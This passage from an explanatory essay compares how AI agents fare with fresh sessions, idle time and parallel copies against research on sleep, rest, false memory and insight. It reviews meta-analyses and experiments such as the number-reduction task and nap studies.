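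Dropping the earlier text slightly improved the best program, though most of the gain only brought it level with that rule. More variety helps only if some of the new candidates are better than the old ones, and here almost none were.

### What agents do without a task

A person whose thoughts wander sometimes comes back with a useful idea. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* covers three runs of each of six models from 2025. The system told the agents they had no task and could do what they wanted, and called each one ten times. They could save notes and message a human operator.

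In seven runs, the agents chose a project and worked through it. In four others, they experimented on themselves. One Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next turn with a message to the operator, but it began by reading its own notes. In the remaining seven runs, the agents wrote philosophy about their own nature. Every GPT-5 and o3 run was spent on a project, and every Claude Opus 4.1 run on philosophy.

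The result that looked most useful came from o3, which read about how ants find food and designed a search method in which simulated ants mark bad routes as well as good ones. It wrote a program to test the method but had no way to run it, so it checked the code by reasoning alone, found four faults and planned to fix them. Nobody measured whether the method works, so the study gives no evidence that free time produced anything useful.

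Free time is also not quite the same as mind-wandering. These agents had no unfinished problem to return to, and the instructions described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration", which may have encouraged projects and self-examination. To learn whether free time helps, researchers would have to give it to agents stuck on a problem and compare them with agents given the same amount of computing to keep working.

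### Ten thousand agents without a break

In September 2026, AI agents solved a famous open problem in mathematics without rest, sleep or daydreams. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, and includes a computer-checkable version. The proof covers the forced case, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 agents found the solution.

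The agents needed about 88 hours, and the computer-checked version took another 17. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Also in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model was general-purpose rather than built to search through proof strategies.

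These results show that a system can solve a very hard problem without tiring, resting or daydreaming, but not that agents can work well with one long, uninterrupted history. According to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, the agents working on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens of output and 2.7 million messages to one another. Spread evenly over 10,000 agents, that is 13 million tokens each, 13 times the million-token window of a model such as Claude Fable 5. Unless the internal model has a far larger window, the agents must have started afresh or shortened their histories many times. They also kept receiving new text from one another.

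The dispute over credit makes it harder to tell how much the agents found on their own. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises a complaint by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. He and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had used AI models heavily in almost a year of work on related problems, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Buckmaster says OpenAI's approach was similar, and that OpenAI said its model had not looked up user data. Even a rumour that a problem has a solution can be a useful hint. The agents still produced a correct proof, but the run is not a clean test of whether tireless agents find new approaches without help from people.

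### Can parallel attempts replace breaks?

A break gives one person another chance to approach a problem without the old wrong idea. A company can get many such chances by starting many copies of an agent. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, 1,000 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 10,000 make it almost certain. But attempts by copies of one model are not independent. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the problem requires an approach the model never tries, the chance of success can't rise above 50 per cent, however many copies work on it.

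The fitness ideas show how alike such copies can be. Deng and colleagues took only the first idea from each person or session and counted how many of the 28 categories ten of these first ideas covered on average:

| Source of the ten first ideas | Categories covered |
|---|---|
| Ten people | 14.29 |
| Ten GPT-4o sessions | 8.71 |
| Ten GPT-4o sessions, each with a different persona | 14.05 |
| Ten GPT-5.6 Sol sessions | 4.22 |

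One idea already covers three categories, and ten sessions of the newer model together added little more than one to that. A single GPT-4o session starts with three categories and adds about one with each further idea, so ten ideas cover about 12, more than the first ideas from ten fresh sessions.

This is consistent with the case for deleting a wrong idea from the context. A fresh session helps a model that has taken a wrong approach it would not usually take, but a model that nearly always starts with the same wrong approach will probably do so again in the next session.

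Designers can make copies differ on purpose. The personas in the table described ordinary people, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. They made the sessions differ from one another as much as people do, but each session then repeated itself more. Listing and revising short titles reduced that repetition. With both methods, 83 sessions produced 240 different combinations of categories, compared with 196 from 83 people. This measures only variety, and many of the ideas may have been poor.

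Parallel attempts therefore work best when the copies start differently and a program can recognise success. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof, so it doesn't matter if thousands of attempts fail. For a product design or a research question, a person has to read the attempts and choose between them, and that person gets tired. A fresh copy will also repeat approaches that earlier copies have ruled out unless it receives notes about them, but those notes can pass on the earlier copies' wrong assumptions.

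## Sleep and the accuracy of memory

A fresh copy of an agent has only the information that someone has copied into its context. People keep memories overnight without such copying, and they usually recall more, though not necessarily more accurately, after a night's sleep than after the same number of hours awake. Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own forgetting in the 1880s and remembered more after a day than his formula predicted, but he attributed the difference to error (Berres, 2023, *The Sleep Benefit in Episodic Memory*). Many experiments since 1924 have found that people recall more after sleep, but researchers still disagree about the size of the benefit and whether it comes from sleep itself or only from a pause in new information.

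### Why new memories could overwrite old ones

McClelland and colleagues argued in 1995 that the brain needs two memory systems, because a network that learns new things quickly tends to overwrite what it learned before. Many items are stored in the strengths of the same connections, so learning about one item can damage what is stored about the others.

Suppose a tiny network predicts whether a bird can fly by adding up a weight for each of the bird's features, where 1 means that it flies and 0 that it doesn't. A robin has wings and is small. A penguin has wings and swims. After each mistake, the network divides the error equally between the features of the bird it has just seen:

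| Lesson | Wings | Small | Swims | Prediction for robin | Prediction for penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penguin | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Robin again | 0.38 | 0.63 | −0.25 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Penguin again | 0.31 | 0.63 | −0.31 | 0.94 | 0 |

The second lesson, on penguins, made the prediction for robins worse because both birds have wings. If the next lesson were about ostriches, the prediction for robins would drop further, to 0.63. Alternating lessons on robins and penguins prevents this. Each round removes three quarters of the remaining error, and the weights settle at one third for wings, two thirds for small and minus one third for swims. These weights give the right answer for both birds.

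In the 1995 proposal, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores each new experience in a pattern that overlaps little with the patterns for other experiences. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly. The hippocampus replays the new experience many times, mixed in with older ones, and each replay changes the connections in the cortex a little. Researchers call this arrangement complementary learning systems.

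The argument is a reason for replay, but not for replay during sleep. It also applies only to systems that learn by changing their connections. An AI agent with frozen weights can't overwrite its knowledge this way, though the problem returns if a company trains the model on what the agent has done.

### From the hippocampus to the cortex

The leading theory of how sleep helps memory is called active systems consolidation. It holds that while a person is awake, the parts of an experience, such as a colleague's face, the room and the words, leave traces in different areas of the cortex, and the hippocampus links them. The memory is then transferred from the hippocampus to the cortex, mainly during slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage, which is most common in the first half of the night.

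*Bayesian meta-analysis reveals the mechanistic role of slow oscillation-spindle coupling* explains that three brain rhythms have to coincide. The slowest is the slow oscillation, in which large groups of cells in the cortex fire together and then fall silent, roughly once a second. The active phase triggers sleep spindles, short bursts of 8 to 16 waves a second that start in the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. Ripples, very fast waves in the hippocampus that accompany replay, occur within the spindles. When the three coincide, the replayed memory reaches the cortex while its cells are active and the spindle has made their connections easier to change. After many repetitions, the cortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

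The first evidence for replay came from rodents. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire only when the animal is in a particular place. *Awake targeted memory reactivation doesn't work* describes the first recordings of such cells firing during sleep in a pattern similar to the one seen during learning. Blocking ripples makes rodents' memory worse, as Parra, Zhang and Radvansky (2026) note in *Should we all just take 10?*, so the ripples seem to contribute to learning.

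Researchers can't detect ripples reliably from outside a person's skull, so most human studies measure slow oscillations and spindles. The meta-analysis of their coupling pools 297 effect sizes from 23 studies, which had an average of 32 participants each. People's retention of what they had learned correlated with the point in the slow oscillation at which their spindles peaked, but the correlation was only 0.07 (interval 0.01 to 0.13). Timing therefore accounts for about 0.5 per cent of the differences in retention. The link was stronger at the front of the head, where spindles peak almost exactly when the slow oscillation does, and weaker in older people.

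Such a small correlation doesn't refute the theory. The timing could be essential and still explain little of the difference between people, because nearly everyone's timing may be good enough. But it does mean a recording of someone's sleep is almost no help in predicting what they will remember.

### How large the benefit is

Berres and her supervisor, Edgar Erdfelder, carried out the largest meta-analysis of sleep and episodic memory, the memory for particular events, such as seeing certain words on a list. They pooled 823 effect sizes from 271 participant groups in studies published between 1967 and 2019. The average benefit of sleep was g = 0.44. They found no obvious evidence of selective reporting, but the benefit fell to 0.28 when they adjusted for possible selective reporting.

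The benefit also depended on how people studied, slept and were tested. For lists of words, it was largest when people recalled the words without help, smaller when they received a cue, and smallest when they only had to recognise words they had seen. It was larger if they had studied the material several times. Studies that measured the change in memory from before sleep to after it found more benefit than studies that tested people only afterwards. A normal night's sleep helped more than a daytime nap.

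Many of these studies compare people who learn in the evening and take the test after a night's sleep with people who learn in the morning and take it that evening. The sleepers might do better only because the evening is a better time to learn or the morning a better time to remember. Berres describes an experiment with 40 people that checked this by also testing some participants six minutes after learning, either in the morning or in the evening. The time of day made no difference.

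That experiment also separated storing a memory from retrieving it. Participants learned pairs of words. Later they listed whatever they could remember, then tried to complete each pair from its first word. Someone who left a pair out of the list but completed it when given the first word had stored the pair but failed to retrieve it. Sleep improved both storage and retrieval, and a second experiment with 60 people gave the same result.

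It is less clear which memories benefit. An influential study found that sleep mainly helped people who knew a test was coming, which is consistent with the idea that the sleeping brain keeps what a person will need later. *Future-relevant memories are not selectively strengthened during sleep* reports two attempts to repeat this finding with pairs of words. People again remembered more after sleep, but expecting the test made no difference. Sleep may also favour weak memories, since these are most at risk of being forgotten. *A complementary learning systems model of how sleep moderates retrieval practice effects* cites studies that support this idea, but the idea is hard to reconcile with the larger benefit that Berres and Erdfelder found for material people had studied repeatedly.

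### Losing sleep

If sleep strengthens memories, losing sleep after learning should weaken them. *A systematic and meta-analytic review of the impact of sleep restriction* (Crowley, Alderman and colleagues, 2024) pooled 125 effect sizes from 39 reports with 1,234 participants. People who slept for 3 to 6.5 hours a night remembered less than people who slept for 7 to 11 hours (g = 0.29, interval 0.13 to 0.44). Excluding nine unusual results reduced the difference to 0.23.

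Losing sleep before learning did about as much harm as losing it afterwards. Consolidation can't explain the harm from earlier sleep loss, because there was nothing yet to consolidate. One explanation is the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, which holds that learning strengthens connections between nerve cells all day. This uses more and more energy and makes the cells respond to signals they should ignore. Slow-wave sleep then weakens connections throughout the brain until the weakest disappear, and the brain can learn again the next day. A simpler explanation is that tired people pay less attention to what they are supposed to learn.

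An earlier meta-analysis found that a whole night without sleep had a moderate effect on memory when it came before learning (0.62) and a small one when it came afterwards (0.28). When Crowley and colleagues combined those results with their own, short nights were not reliably better for memory than no sleep at all. This doesn't show that the two are equally harmful, because when they looked only at sleep lost before learning, a sleepless night was clearly worse than a short one (0.63 against 0.20). Their abstract reports this difference for sleep lost after learning, but in their results it is for sleep lost before.

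Part of the harm may come from being tired during the test. *Sleep Deprivation and Memory*, the earlier meta-analysis, found that a sleepless night after learning had a smaller effect if people caught up on sleep before the test. Some of what tired people seemed to have forgotten was probably still in memory.

Depriving people of slow-wave sleep appeared to be especially harmful (0.85, compared with 0.40 for rapid-eye-movement or REM sleep, the stage most associated with dreaming). That would support active systems consolidation, but the difference disappeared when Crowley and colleagues removed the unusual results.

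These studies are also very small. On average, they had a 15 per cent chance of detecting the average effect of 0.29. Those that compared separate groups had 34 participants on average. With 17 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, which is more than twice the average effect. Any single study that reports a statistically significant result has therefore probably overstated the effect.

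### Triggering replay on purpose

Sleep deprivation also affects mood and attention, so a more precise test is to trigger replay of only some memories while people sleep. In 2007, researchers released a smell while participants learned where objects were on a grid, then released it again during slow-wave sleep. The participants remembered the locations better afterwards. The smell did not help when it was released again during REM sleep or while they were awake, and it did not improve a finger-tapping skill. Two years later, another team paired each object with its own sound, such as a miaow for a cat, and quietly played some of the sounds during slow-wave sleep. People later placed the objects whose sounds had been played more accurately than the others.

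*Promoting memory consolidation during sleep* pools 91 such experiments with 2,004 participants. Cues during sleep improved memory with an average effect size of 0.29, and the benefits were similar in slow-wave sleep and the lighter stage before it. Cues during REM sleep or waking had no reliable effect. Because researchers control which memories are cued, this is the best evidence that replay during sleep, and not just rest or quiet, helps people remember.

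But small studies reported much larger effects than big ones, a sign of publication bias. One correction reduced the benefit to 0.18 and another to 0.13. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about which results had gone unpublished, the benefit disappeared. The studies also compared cued memories with uncued ones, so the cues may partly have shifted replay from some memories to others without increasing the total.

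Cues can also impair memory. In *Effects of targeted memory reactivation during sleep at home*, people played themselves foreign words during the night. The words helped only those who slept undisturbed, and made memory worse in the people they disturbed.

### When the brain waves grow but memory doesn't

Another technique acts on the slow oscillations directly. A device detects the rising part of the wave and plays a short burst of noise, which makes the oscillations and spindles larger. In the first well-known study, in 2013, people who heard the noise remembered far more word pairs the next day (d = 1.08).

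Harlow, Jané and colleagues (2023), in *Memory retention following acoustic stimulation in slow-wave sleep*, analysed 12 studies of this kind with 206 participants and found that the benefit had shrunk steadily from year to year. Their model estimates the benefit at 0.99 in 2013 and −0.39 in 2021, which means that by 2021 people remembered less with the noise than without it. Publication year accounted for about 92 per cent of the differences between studies, and no other feature they recorded explained the decline. This pattern would appear if an early study overstated the benefit and later attempts to repeat it were more careful.

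In some of the later studies, the oscillations and spindles did get larger, but memory did not improve. This is a problem for the theory, because if these waves drive consolidation, larger ones should improve memory. The theory could still be right if the noise disturbs the waves' fine timing with the hippocampus, which nobody measured.

Harlow and colleagues also estimate that 34 per cent of participants heard the noise in their sleep and so knew which condition they were in. They found almost no test–retest reliability in the memory scores. The correlation between participants' scores on two occasions was 0.01, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.21, so how much someone retained on one night was practically useless for predicting how much they would retain on another.

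Low reliability makes it hard to find any link between a person's sleep and their memory. A standard formula shows how much it shrinks a correlation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the memory score × reliability of the sleep measure)

A memory score with a reliability of 0.01 would yield an observed correlation of only 0.1, even if the true correlation were perfect and the sleep measure had no error. With a reliability of 0.21, the top of the interval, the observed correlation would be 0.46. So the correlation of 0.07 between spindle timing and memory may be small because the timing hardly matters or because the memory scores are so noisy. The same calculation is a reason to distrust small studies that report strong correlations between brain waves and memory. It does not undermine comparisons of averages in the same way, because random errors in individual scores tend to cancel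 out across many people.

### Does sleep correct mistakes or add them?

People who remember more after sleep may also have more false memories, which psychologists study with the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) task. Participants see a list of related words, such as "nurse", "hospital" and "sick". The list leaves out the word that best fits its theme, "doctor", which researchers call the lure. Later, many participants confidently remember seeing the lure.

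Newbury and Monaghan (2018), in *When does sleep affect veridical and false memory consolidation?*, pooled 13 experiments with 596 participants. Sleep had no reliable overall effect on memory for words that had been on the lists or for lures. For lures, the average was 0.13, but the interval ran from −0.28 to 0.54, and the experiments differed widely. Much of the variation went along with the length of the lists:

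| Words per list | Experiments | Effect of sleep on false memories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.68 to 1.12 |
| 12 | 5 | −0.51 to 1.32 |
| 15 | 5 | −0.97 to 0.17 |

People who slept had more false memories than people who stayed awake when the word lists were short, but mostly fewer when the lists were longest. Newbury and Monaghan suggest that a long list brings the lure (a related word that wasn't on the list) to mind so strongly that sleep adds little, while after a short list sleep can still strengthen the association. But all five experiments with 15-word lists tested recognition, whereas most of those with 12-word lists tested recall. Seeing the lure in a test may help a rested person notice that it wasn't on the list, so the type of test could explain part of the pattern.

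Mak, O'Hagan and colleagues (2023) tested the prediction about short lists in *A registered report testing the effect of sleep on Deese-Roediger-McDermott false memory*. In a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan before the researchers collect data. The 488 participants studied 20 lists of eight words and then wrote down all the words they could remember, either straight away or 12 hours later, after a night's sleep or a day awake.

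People who had slept recalled more of the words on the lists and wrote down fewer unrelated words that had not been on any list. But once the researchers accounted for those unrelated errors, the people who had slept recalled more lures. People also made more unrelated errors in the evening than in the morning, even straight after learning, so without the immediate tests the researchers would have overestimated how much of the improvement came from sleep. Conte, Malloggi and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Sleep and False Memory Production* that sleep increased both true and false memories, though with only 20 people in each group.

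Sleep therefore seems to make people less likely to "remember" a word that has nothing to do with the lists, but more likely to "remember" an unlisted word that fits their theme. We would expect this if sleep strengthens what related memories have in common. The network in the bird example also ended up with a weight for wings that reflected both birds but differed from what it first learned about either. Extracting a common theme is often useful and may matter for how people discover solutions, but it counts as a mistake in a word-list test.

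The proposed mechanism can't check a memory against the facts, because the sleeping brain has only its own record of the day. If someone misheard a Thursday deadline as Friday, replay would strengthen the wrong date. A memory that fits a familiar pattern can also feel more certain than it should. After a meeting about a delayed project, a person may wrongly remember that a colleague blamed the supplier, because someone usually does in such meetings. They would have to check the minutes to catch either mistake.

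The evidence on cues during sleep is too limited to show whether replay itself creates false memories. *Promoting memory consolidation during sleep* found no effect of cues on false memories (g = −0.01), but this result comes from only four experiments.

### Sleep or just quiet?

A sleeping person also learns almost nothing new, and that alone could explain why they remember more. The hippocampus may have limited capacity, so that it can consolidate old memories only when it isn't forming new ones. If so, any quiet period should help. Or the memories may be equally strong whether or not the person sleeps, and a day of new experiences makes the right one harder to find. Berres thinks that active consolidation and reduced interference both contribute.

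One way to tell them apart is to add interference after sleep. Participants learn pairs of words, spend 12 hours asleep or awake, and then learn new pairs that share a word with the old ones. If sleep strengthens the old pairs, learning the new ones should disrupt them less. Two influential studies found this. Bailes, Caldwell and colleagues (2020) repeated the procedure in *Does sleep protect memories against interference?* and could not reproduce the result. Abel, Nickl and colleagues (2023), in *The role of sleep for memory consolidation*, point out that the original sample was small and that later findings have been mixed.

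Other studies test the effect of quiet rest without sleep. Participants typically learn a list of words or a story and take a first test. They then spend about ten minutes either sitting quietly, often with their eyes closed, or doing a demanding task, such as looking for differences between two pictures. A second test measures how much they have forgotten.

*Effects of wakeful rest on memory consolidation* (2025) pools 82 such comparisons from 37 studies. Quiet rest improved memory by an average of 0.448 (interval 0.339 to 0.557). Seven days later, the benefit was still 0.270, although that estimate is much less certain. At first sight, ten minutes of quiet rest seems to help memory as much as a night's sleep.

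The average is misleading, because it mixes people who benefit a lot with people who hardly benefit. Parra and colleagues analysed 142 effect sizes from 51 studies and separated the groups:

| Participants | Benefit of quiet rest (g) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with amnesia | 1.18 | 0.74 to 1.61 |
| Healthy older adults | 0.57 | 0.40 to 0.74 |
| Healthy young and middle-aged adults | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |

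The research began with people with amnesia who cannot retain new memories. In a 2004 study, six such patients heard word lists or stories and then either took psychological tests or rested in a dark room for up to an hour. They remembered more after resting than after taking the tests. Much of their forgetting must therefore have come from what they did after learning rather than from the passage of time. However, the studies of patients are small and show signs of publication bias.

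For healthy younger adults, even 0.20 may be too high an estimate of the benefit of rest. Without nine unusual results, the estimate falls to 0.15. In some studies, everyone did a short distracting task between the rest period and the second test. The benefit in those studies was only 0.07, which could easily be due to chance, compared with 0.26 in studies without such a task. If rest had made the memories stronger, a few minutes of distraction shouldn't have removed the advantage. The advantage may have arisen partly because one group came to the test rested while the other had just finished a demanding task. However, the two sets of studies also differ in other ways, and the 2025 meta-analysis found a benefit seven days later, which suggests that rest does strengthen memories.

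Some individual studies of young people have also found no memory benefit from rest. In *Resting States and Memory Consolidation*, Humiston, Tucker and colleagues (2019) repeated an experiment from their own laboratory with a plan fixed in advance and found no significant benefit. In *Wakeful rest and memory consolidation in an ecologically valid educational setting*, Seban, Šikl and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to ordinary studying. After reading a text, 161 university students spent eight minutes resting, using social media, doing maths or reading something else. Those who rested remembered no more than the others. In pilot work, Parra and colleagues noticed that students asked to sit quietly for ten minutes were often visibly impatient and wanted to use their phones, so some may not have rested at all.

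Quiet waking shares part of the mechanism with sleep. *Recurrence of task-related electroencephalographic activity during post-training quiet rest and sleep* describes how acetylcholine, a chemical whose level is high during active learning, drops in both states, and how ripples and replay occur in the hippocampus. Spindles, however, occur only in sleep. Cues that trigger replay have helped people in slow-wave sleep but not while awake, which suggests that sleep adds something that quiet waking lacks.

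Subtracting the average benefit of quiet rest from that of sleep doesn't show how much sleep adds, because the rest experiments compare ten quiet minutes with ten busy ones, while the sleep experiments compare a whole night with a whole day. Daytime naps allow a fairer comparison, because the control group often spends the same 90 minutes awake on quiet activities. Berres and Erdfelder found that naps helped memory less than a night's sleep did. That fits the idea that quiet provides part of the benefit, since both groups in a nap study get some quiet, but a nap is also much shorter than a night. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare sleep, true rest and ordinary activity over the same length of time, in groups of several hundred people.

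## Sleep and the discovery of solutions

If sleep strengthens what related memories have in common, it could help someone notice a pattern across many separate experiences. Some stories about scientists fit this idea. Otto Loewi, who won a Nobel Prize for showing that nerve cells communicate through chemicals, reported waking one night with the idea for the crucial experiment. We can't tell from such stories whether sleep helped, because people rarely record the times they woke up still stuck.

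### A shortcut hidden in strings of digits

Much of the research uses the number-reduction task. Participants see a string of eight digits, each a 1, 4 or 9, and reduce it to a single digit with two rules. Two identical digits give the same digit, and two different digits give the third one, so 1 and 4 give 9. Participants begin with the first two digits, then combine each result with the next digit in the string. For the string 1 1 4 4 9 4 9 4, the steps are:

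| Step | Digits combined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 and 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 and 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 and 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 and 9 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 and 4 | 9 |

The last result, 9, is the answer. The second result is also 9, because the researchers design every string so that the last three results repeat the previous three in reverse order. Anyone who notices this can stop after two steps. Nobody tells participants about the shortcut, but they know they may enter the final answer as soon as they have it. Those who discover the shortcut abruptly start answering after the second step, so researchers can see when they found it.

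Ullrich Wagner and colleagues used this task in 2004 in the best-known experiment on sleep and insight. Wagner also worked on a later review of it and its follow-ups, by Verleger, Rose and colleagues (2013), in *Insights into sleep's role for insight*. Three groups practised on 90 strings, spent eight hours asleep or awake, and then worked on up to 300 more. Two control groups had no practice before their night or day:

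| Group | Found the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Practice, then a night's sleep | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Practice, then a night awake | 5 of 22 (23%) |
| Practice, then a day awake | 5 of 22 (23%) |
| No practice, tested in the morning after sleep | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| No practice, tested in the evening after a day awake | 5 of 20 (25%) |

People who had spent an ordinary day awake did no better than people who had been up all night, so tiredness can't explain the gap. People who first saw the task after a night's sleep also did no better, so sleep helped only those who had already practised, and a fresher mind in the morning can't explain the gap either.

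The sleepers who found the shortcut needed another four or five blocks of 30 strings on average after waking, and nobody reported a relevant thought or dream during the break. If sleep helped, it prepared people to find the shortcut later, while working.

The size of the benefit is very uncertain. The share of sleepers who found the shortcut was 36 percentage points higher than in the two waking groups combined, with a confidence interval from roughly 12 to 60. Some people may also start out more likely to find the shortcut. In another experiment that Verleger and colleagues describe, 26 people did a similar task without a break, and the six who eventually found the shortcut already differed from the others in brain activity during the first block. A few more such people in one group of 22 would noticeably change the sleepers' advantage.

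### Later attempts with the same task

The same team tried to find out which part of the night matters. Slow-wave sleep is most common in the first half and REM sleep in the second, so 55 people did the task before and after three hours of sleep in one half or the other. After early sleep, 9 of 29 people found the shortcut (31 per cent), and after late sleep, 5 of 26 did (19 per cent). These rates are close to those for people who stayed awake in the 2004 study. Verleger and colleagues attribute the low rates to the stress of waking in the middle of the night and to the missing half of the sleep.

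They also tested whether sleep turns unconscious knowledge into conscious knowledge. Some participants had begun to respond faster to the predictable digits before they slept, a sign that they had picked up the pattern without realising it. Seven of these 26 people later found the shortcut, as did seven of the 29 who had shown no such sign. The researchers emphasise that people with unconscious knowledge found the shortcut more often after early sleep than after late sleep, a comparison based on 13 people in each group.

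Other laboratories have had less success. In *Overnight exposure to pink noise could jeopardize sleep-dependent insight and pattern detection*, four of the people who slept in silence (18 per cent) found the shortcut and none of those who stayed awake did, a difference that could be due to chance. *Schizotypy and Performance on an Insight Problem-Solving Task* reports a larger study, in which 120 people did the task online at home. Those who slept between the two sessions were no more likely to find the shortcut than those who didn't. The researchers couldn't monitor sleep or control what people did between sessions, which may have hidden a benefit, but a large effect should have been visible.

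### Two nap studies that disagree

People falling asleep first pass through a light stage called N1, then enter N2, a deeper stage with sleep spindles. In *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot* (2021), Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues tested whether N1 alone helps people find solutions. They gave 103 people the number-reduction task, then had them rest for 20 minutes in a reclining chair with their eyes closed and a bottle in one hand. Thomas Edison supposedly napped holding an object so that the noise of it falling would wake him before he slept deeply.

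*N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments* (Löwe, Petzka and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered study of 90 people that used this procedure with a different task. Participants saw a cloud of moving dots and pressed one of two buttons. At first, only the direction of movement indicated the correct button, and it was often hard to see. After 350 trials, the colour of the dots began to indicate it too, but participants weren't told. Anyone who noticed could then answer almost perfectly.

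Both teams left out people who discovered the rule before the break, and Löwe and colleagues also dropped seven people with poor recordings. These are the results for the others:

| Deepest stage during the break | Found the rule, Lacaux and colleagues | Found the rule, Löwe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Awake throughout | 15 of 49 (31%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| N1 | 20 of 24 (83%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
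| N2 | 2 of 14 (14%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

Löwe and colleagues had predicted that N1 sleep would help and N2 sleep would not. Instead, people who reached N2 did better than those who stayed awake (p = 0.038), while people who reached only N1 did not (p = 0.75). The benefit of N2 needs to be confirmed in a new study because the team had not predicted it. The N2 group's lead over the N1 group could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

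Neither team could assign people to a stage of sleep. Everyone had the same break, and the teams grouped people by whether they fell asleep and how deeply. People who fall asleep quickly in a laboratory may be more relaxed or more short of sleep than those who don't, and this could affect how they work afterwards. Lacaux and colleagues found no differences between their groups in motivation or in performance before the break, which makes such an effect less likely but doesn't rule it out.

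Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict. The digit shortcut is complicated and present from the start, whereas the colour rule is simple and had applied for only 50 trials before the nap. But the 2004 experiment used the same task as Lacaux and colleagues, and the sleepers who found the shortcut spent more than half the night in N2. If reaching N2 removed the benefit, a full night's sleep should have removed it too, unless later stages restored it.

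The proposed explanations also have gaps. The successful N1 group slept for little more than a minute on average, without the spindles that the leading theory of memory consolidation depends on. Lacaux and colleagues suggest that drifting off combines loose, dreamlike associations with enough control to recognise a good idea. However, people who reported dreamlike images were no more likely to find the shortcut, even if the images concerned the task. People also found the shortcut an average of 94 strings after the break. Löwe and colleagues speculate that deeper sleep weakens some connections between nerve cells, giving people a "clean slate", but they did not measure those connections.

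### Puzzles that sleep did not help people solve

Participants in these experiments already had a method that worked and did not know there was anything to discover. In *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*, Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues (2018) studied problems that people knew they had not solved. Their 77 participants watched videos of ten magic tricks, such as one in which one of three coins vanishes, and tried to work out how the magician did them. They also tried three classic puzzles, one of which was to correct the equation VIII = VI − II by moving a single matchstick. The solution is to move a match from the equals sign to the minus sign, which gives VIII − VI = II.

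After a first attempt at the problems, one group slept for three hours in the afternoon and another read magazines and played board games. Two control groups slept or stayed awake before they saw the problems, then made both attempts in a row. On the second attempt, people solved 1.4 more tricks on average, and neither the break nor sleep made a detectable difference. Sleep did not help with the classic puzzles either.

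The first attempt lasted only 30 seconds for each trick and up to a minute for each puzzle. Breaks tend to help more after longer work, so participants may not have been stuck long enough to benefit. The waking break didn't help, which also suggests that the magic tricks were a poor test of any kind of incubation.

Svenja Brodt led a second experiment from the same laboratory, which used riddles, anagrams and a task of spotting a change in a picture. *An afternoon nap facilitates analogical transfer in creative problem solving* (Westerberg, Fickle and colleagues, 2024) reports that sleep made no difference to any of them. A waking break did not help with the anagrams or the pictures either. Löwe and colleagues also cite Cordi and Rasch's *How robust are sleep-mediated memory benefits?* (2021) as a negative result, though it is mainly about memory.

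Sleep has not been shown to help with problems that have no single right answer either. In *Ill-Defined Problem Solving Does Not Benefit From Daytime Napping*, people who napped found solutions no better and no more creative than those of people who stayed awake. Losing sleep may also do little harm to such thinking, based on *Partial sleep deprivation with a 2-h time-in-bed...* (Motomura, Iwayama and colleagues, 2026), which compared young men who had only two hours in bed with others who slept normally. However, with only 27 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

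### Sleeping on a video game

*Sleep Facilitates Problem Solving With No Additional Gain Through Targeted Memory Reactivation* (Beijamini, Valentin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether sleep helps people solve a problem they are stuck on. Participants played a video game in which they guided an egg-shaped character past obstacles, using tools such as a crane to move boxes. The final level required a new idea, lifting the character itself with the crane. People who had failed to solve it in ten minutes tried again after a night's sleep or a day awake. Of those who had slept, 13 of 21 solved it, compared with 5 of 21 who had stayed awake. The sleepers who succeeded had spent an average of 97 minutes in slow-wave sleep, compared with 67 minutes for those who failed.

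The sleepers took the second test in the morning and the others in the evening, and this time there was no control group to check whether the time of day mattered. A second experiment raises more doubt. The researchers played sounds from the game to people during slow-wave sleep, during REM sleep or while they were awake. In those groups, 56, 58 and 57 per cent solved the level, so people who had spent the day awake did as well as the sleepers.

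Perhaps the sounds helped the people who were awake, or perhaps the waking group in the first experiment did unusually badly. Across both experiments, 34 of 58 sleepers (59 per cent) and 17 of 42 waking participants (40 per cent) solved the level. That difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07).

### Analogies and REM sleep

People often fail to notice that they already know the solution to a similar problem. In a classic example, people read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. When they then hear about a doctor who needs to destroy a tumour with rays, they often don't think of the similar solution, which is to aim several rays at the tumour from different directions, each too weak to harm healthy tissue.

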